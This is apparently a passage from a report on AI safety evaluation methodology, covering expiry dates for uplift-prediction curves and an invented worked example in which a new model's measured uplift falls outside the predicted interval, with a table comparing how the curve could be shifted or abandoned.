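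*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes another kind of trigger, for AI that automates AI research. The method is to measure progress, estimate the usual trend and check whether a new model breaks it. The same steps could work for biology scores, but they would miss any change the scores don't capture. A team should therefore also randomly choose some models for trials, including ones with low predicted uplift.

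The curve also needs an expiry date, because users and their tools change even if no new model sets off a trigger. Twelve months is a reasonable starting point if trials run about twice a year. The period should start at the last trial session, not at publication. The Active Site results appeared six months after the final session, so half of the twelve months would already have passed by then. Developers can still use an expired curve for planning, but they shouldn't use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

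### A failed prediction

Suppose the invented curve from the six-model example is now fitted to twelve models and still has the equation *L* = 0.29 + 0.23θ. A new model has an ability of 2.0. The curve predicts a log odds ratio of 0.76, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.46 that includes the error from the control arms. In the trial, 55% of the control arm and 88% of people with the new model succeed. The log odds ratio is 1.79, which is 0.33 above the top of the interval. The prediction scores 1.40 + 40 × 0.33 ≈ 15. An interval twice as wide would have contained the result and scored 2.8.

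The team then has to decide whether to shift the curve or discard it. One result isn't enough to decide, but the trial also included two older models. The table shows two possible sets of results for those models.

| Arm | Predicted success | If users have improved | If the new model is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Older model, ability 0.5 | 65% | 84% | 65% |
| Older model, ability 1.5 | 70% | 87% | 70% |
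| New model, ability 2.0 | 72% | 88% | 88% |

If all three models did better than predicted, as in the third column, the slope still holds but the curve is too low. People have probably become better at using AI, since the older models are unchanged. The team can raise the whole curve by 1.03 on the log odds scale. A control arm that did badly by chance would also make every model look better, but with 75 people per model and 150 in the control arm, the shift is about four times its sampling error. The team should widen the interval for the next prediction because users may keep improving.

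In the last column, the older models did as predicted, so raising the curve would make it wrong for them. Refitting the curve with the new result wouldn't work either. The slope would steepen from 0.23 to 0.38, but the line would still predict an odds ratio of only 2.9 for the new model, whose measured odds ratio was 6.0. The prediction for the stronger of the two older models would also rise from 1.9 to 2.4, even though the trial had confirmed 1.9.

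The team should stop using the curve for the new model and its successors, and keep it only for models like the older ones. If the new model differs because it works as an agent, for example, the next trial should include at least two other agents of different ability and a chatbot version of the new model. Until those results are in, the team has only one measured uplift for agents and can't estimate how uplift changes with benchmark score, so it can't use benchmark scores to clear the next agent for release.
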